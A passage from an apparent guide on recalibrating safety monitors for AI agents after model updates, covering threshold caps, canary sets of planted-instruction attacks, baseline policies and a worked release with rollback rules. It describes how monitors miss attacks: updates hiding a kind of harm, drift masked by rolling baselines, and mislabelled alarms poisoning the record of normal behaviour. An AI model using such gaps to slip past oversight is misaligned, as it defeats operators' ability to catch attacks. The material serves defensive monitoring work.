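A *cap on cumulative movement* turns this comparison into a rule. If raising the threshold more than 0.3 above its originally approved value requires a full review, the weekly updates in the example stop after six weeks, when detection is still 65%. The cap must apply to the total change, because a limit on each update would have allowed all 26 updates.

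Scores from different models may not be on the same scale. A threshold of 3 on a new model can be stricter than a threshold of 2 on the old one, so after a model update the operator has to cap something other than the change in the threshold, such as the change in the alarm rate on the original set. A legitimate change can also exceed the cap, so exceeding it should prompt a person to find the reason rather than automatically block the update.

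### A canary set for each kind of harm

All these safeguards work on records that are supposed to be benign. To check whether the new monitor still detects attacks, the operator needs a *canary set*, a collection of labelled harmful cases held back for testing.

Shire and Kim tried a set of canaries against their simulated attacks, in which an update hid one kind of harm from the probe. They used between 47 and 99 labelled prompts for each of three kinds of harm, and compared detection before and after the update. In the stronger version of the attack, detection of the targeted harm fell by at least ten points in eight cases, even after they reset the threshold, and the canaries revealed the drop in all eight.

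The canaries raised no false alarm in 603 comparisons with harmless updates, but this was guaranteed because Shire and Kim had used those comparisons to set the alarm level. They also designed the check after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker tried to get around it. The canaries estimated the drop in detection only roughly, coming within a factor of 1.5 of the true loss in five of nine cases.

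Small canary sets give imprecise estimates for the same reason that small benign sets do. Suppose a monitor catches 45 of 60 canaries before an update and 39 afterwards, because it now misses eight that it used to catch and catches two that it used to miss. If losses and gains were equally likely, a result at least this bad would occur about 5% of the time, so this ten-percentage-point drop is barely distinguishable from chance. With 240 canaries and the same proportions, the probability of a result at least this bad would be about 1 in 10,000.

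Operators need to measure detection separately for each kind of harm. If there are ten equally common kinds and the monitor loses 30 points of detection on one of them, the overall rate falls by only three points. Separate measurement requires large canary sets, since 240 cases for each of ten kinds is 2,400 labelled attacks. Most operators will have to stage many of these attacks and accept less precise estimates for less damaging kinds.

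A canary set protects only against the kinds of harm it contains, and only while attackers don't know what is in it. It also stops being a fair test once anyone uses it to improve the monitor. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) gives an example. Its monitor compares requests to a coding agent with example sentences that describe good and bad behaviour. After Wang examined the monitor's mistakes on 100 test prompts and added ten example sentences based on those mistakes, its AUROC on the same prompts rose from 0.835 to 0.923. Wang warns that the higher figure doesn't show how well the monitor would do on new prompts. The abstract gives a figure of 0.83 for a separate test set, but the body of the paper describes those results as still to come.

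When a monitor reads behaviour, stored canaries test only whether it recognises attacks carried out by the old agent. A new agent may follow a planted instruction in a different way, so the operator should also stage the attacks against the new agent in a simulated environment. If the agent refuses the instruction, that is a good sign about the agent, but it doesn't show whether the monitor would have caught the attack.

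### Comparing two versions of a monitor

Compass also has an automatic test for whether to adopt an update. Users mark each alarm as right or wrong. When an alarm is marked wrong, Compass multiplies the weight of the example that caused it by 0.7 and adds the request that raised it as a new example of good behaviour. This is efficient, but a user who marks a correct alarm as wrong adds a bad request to the record of normal behaviour.

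Before adopting the new examples, the system tests the old and new versions on the same prompts. It accepts the new version if AUROC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if AUROC falls by more than 0.01, and otherwise marks the result as marginal. This rule is useful because it requires a measured improvement before an update goes into service.

The limits are too fine for a test set this small. With 50 prompts of each kind, AUROC depends on 2,500 pairs of one good and one bad prompt, so a version passes if a net 13 more pairs are in the right order. This can happen when the score of a single good prompt improves enough to pass those of 13 bad ones. Using the same prompts for both versions removes some of the noise, but a gain this small is still weak evidence. Like any test based on AUROC, the gate also doesn't measure the alarm rate at the threshold.

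*RADE*'s drift measure, the share of decisions that differ between two consecutive versions, covers part of that gap. For a monitor, the decision is whether to raise an alarm. Suppose the old and new versions each flag 20 of 2,000 benign cases, so both have a false-positive rate of 1%. If only eight cases are flagged by both, the new version has dropped 12 alarms and added 12 others, so 1.2% of decisions have changed. An analyst can read all 24 cases in an afternoon and may find that the new alarms all concern one supplier.

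The share of changed decisions can't reveal a mistake that both versions make, so *RADE* also checks correctness separately. It recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of shifted cases and a fresh one, because the permanent set gradually stops resembling the system's current work.

### Rolling baselines or suspension

How often to approve a new baseline depends on how quickly normal behaviour changes and how much harm an undetected attack could do. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends *rolling baselines*, which drop old data as new data arrive. AWS argues that a monitor using a baseline fixed at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. The guidance suggests weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and windows of a month or longer for stable ones. It covers measures such as the number of reasoning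 steps, the choice of tools and how often the agent passes a task to a person.

A rolling baseline takes little work and keeps false alarms down, but it can hide the slow changes that AWS wants it to catch. Suppose a measure rises by 0.1 standard deviations a week, and the monitor compares each week with the average of the previous four. The latest week is always just 0.25 standard deviations above the baseline, so it never looks unusual. A fixed baseline would show a difference of two standard deviations after 20 weeks and more than five after a year.

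After a sudden change, a rolling window mixes old and new behaviour until the old data drop out. A four-week window therefore matches neither version of the agent for most of a month, and any attack during that time can become part of the new baseline.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose the opposite policy for model updates. When the provider releases a new version, the firm suspends the agent immediately and discards its baseline and recent monitoring data. It then repeats the agent's tests, builds a new baseline and threshold, and lets the agent resume only if it passes. The firm can make no exceptions for agents in the top two of three risk classes.

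With this policy, an agent never works under a baseline from a model that the firm knows has been replaced. But the agent can't work during the tests. If the purchasing agent handles 1,000 orders a day and the tests take three days, people must place 3,000 orders by hand or delay them. A firm whose agents all use the same provider's model could have to stop every agent at once. The policy also depends on knowing that the model has changed. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose checking the provider's version number every hour for the riskiest agents, but this check misses any change the provider makes without updating the number.

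Neither source tests its policy on real agents. AWS offers guidance without experimental results. Narayanan and Nagaraj ran a simulation of 17 agents using artificial data and no language model. Their monitor flagged all seven agents whose behaviour they had shifted and none of the other ten, but the shifts were large. The simulation also didn't include a model update or measure the downsides of suspending an agent.

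Rolling baselines suit measures of cost and efficiency, where the agent changes often and a missed problem is easy to reverse. Suspension suits agents that can make large payments or other irreversible changes, particularly if someone has a reason to attack them. The two policies can be combined, since AWS mainly addresses gradual change and the suspension rule applies to a known replacement. The purchasing firm could use a rolling baseline for the number of supplier lookups and require a full rebuild for the monitor that guards payments.

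If the provider keeps the old model available for a while, the firm can often avoid the downtime as well by running the old agent and monitor while it tests their replacements. If the old model is no longer available, the new agent can prepare orders without permission to pay, and a person can approve each payment until the new baseline is ready.

### One release from trigger to rollback

The numbers in this example release are all invented. The purchasing firm now handles 5,000 orders a week. Its monitor is an activation probe that looks for planted instructions in the requests and supplier pages the agent reads, so the old labels will still be valid for a new model. The firm has 3,000 stored benign cases for setting the threshold and 2,000 for testing it, along with an original reference set of 1,000. For each of three kinds of planted instruction, it also has two sealed sets of 200 canaries.

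The provider announces that it will withdraw the current model in ten weeks. The firm keeps that model in service and starts testing its successor. It writes down its acceptance limits before it sees any results, as a medical-device maker with a change plan does. Someone other than the engineer who builds the new baseline will decide whether it meets those limits.

The engineer replays the 2,000 benign test cases through both models with the old probe and threshold. The old model produces 20 alarms and the new one 128, so without recalibration the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 6.4% and the monitor would fail closed.

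About 600 of the 3,000 cases for setting the threshold are recent additions. Analysts read the 50 with the highest scores and find two that contain planted instructions. They remove both and report them as attacks that the old monitor missed. With 2,998 cases left and a 1% target, the conformal rule puts the new threshold at the 29th-highest score. Keeping the two attacks would have changed the threshold very little, so the review is useful mainly because it found them.

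**Canaries.** The new threshold brings the false-positive rate back to its target, but the probe now misses more of the canary instructions to add goods that nobody requested. It caught 144 of those 200 canaries (72%) on the old model and catches only 118 (59%) on the new one. Across all three kinds of canary, detection falls from 75% to 69.5%. That overall drop might have been accepted, but each kind has its own limit, and the drop for unrequested goods blocks the release.

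The engineer retrains the probe on the new model, using labelled cases that are not in any test set, and sets a new threshold. The second check uses the other sealed canaries because the result of the first check influenced the repair.

| Check | Acceptance limit | New threshold only | Retrained probe and new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms on 2,000 benign test cases | 10 to 30 | 23 | 18 |
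| Alarms on the original set of 1,000 | 5 to 20 | 13 | 11 |
| Net canaries lost: redirected payments | at most 10 of 200 | 3 | 2 |
| Net canaries lost: leaked customer data | at most 10 of 200 | 4 | none (2 gained) |
| Net canaries lost: unrequested goods | at most 10 of 200 | 26 | 5 |

These limits allow for chance variation. A correctly set threshold would produce between 10 and 30 alarms on the benign test cases more than 90% of the time. If 30 of 200 canary decisions changed at random, the net loss would exceed ten about 2% of the time. Tighter limits would accept fewer bad monitors but reject more good ones.

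On the benign test cases, the old and new monitors disagree about 22 orders, or 1.1%. Analysts read all 22 and find that seven of the ten new false alarms come from one supplier, whose pages contain long delivery instructions. The firm accepts those seven because it seldom buys from that supplier.

**Trial run.** Stored cases can't reveal every mistake. In an example from Narayanan and Nagaraj, the calibration itself is wrong. Their monitor compares the average of 500 reference runs with the average of the latest 100, but a common shortcut sets the threshold by comparing two halves of the reference set, 250 runs each. Sampling noise grows with the sum of one over each group's size, which is 0.012 for the live comparison and only 0.008 for the two halves, so the threshold was too low. It was meant to flag 5% of unchanged high-risk agents, but in their simulation it flagged about 90%. A few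 days of live data would have exposed the problem.

For two weeks, the purchasing firm gives the new agent copies of all 10,000 orders but no permission to pay, while the old agent handles the real orders. Analysts read every alarm from either monitor.

| Result over 10,000 orders | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 114 | 121 |
| Confirmed attacks | 14 | 15 |
| False alarms | 100 | 106 |

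The new monitor passes because its number of false alarms falls within the range the firm had set, 50 to 150. Both monitors caught the same 13 attacks. The old monitor also caught one that the new one missed, and the new monitor caught two that the old one missed. The attack that only the old monitor caught scored just below the new threshold, and the firm adds it to a future canary set.

Analysts also read 300 randomly chosen orders that neither monitor flagged and find no attacks. The 95% upper bound on the share of attacks among unflagged orders is about 1%, so both monitors could still have missed nearly 100 attacks in two weeks. The evidence for the new monitor's detection rate therefore comes mostly from the canaries.

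**Approval and rollback.** The reviewer approves the release, and the new agent takes over with its new monitor. The firm keeps the old model, probe, threshold and reference set together, because the old probe can't be trusted on the new model. It expects about 60 alarms a week and investigates any week with fewer than 37 or more than 83, roughly three standard deviations either way if alarms are independent. An unusual count alone doesn't lead to a rollback. The firm returns to the old version if any of the following happens:

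- analysts confirm more than 100 false alarms in a week, a false-positive rate of about 2%
- a weekly run of the canaries shows a net loss of more than ten for any kind of harm
- an attack leads to a payment without an alarm, and a replay shows that the old monitor would have caught it

The weekly canary run uses the same cases each time, so a marked change in scores would also suggest an unannounced change in the model. The firm can roll back only until the provider withdraws the old model. After that, if the new monitor breaks one of these limits, a person must approve every payment until the firm has repaired the monitor.
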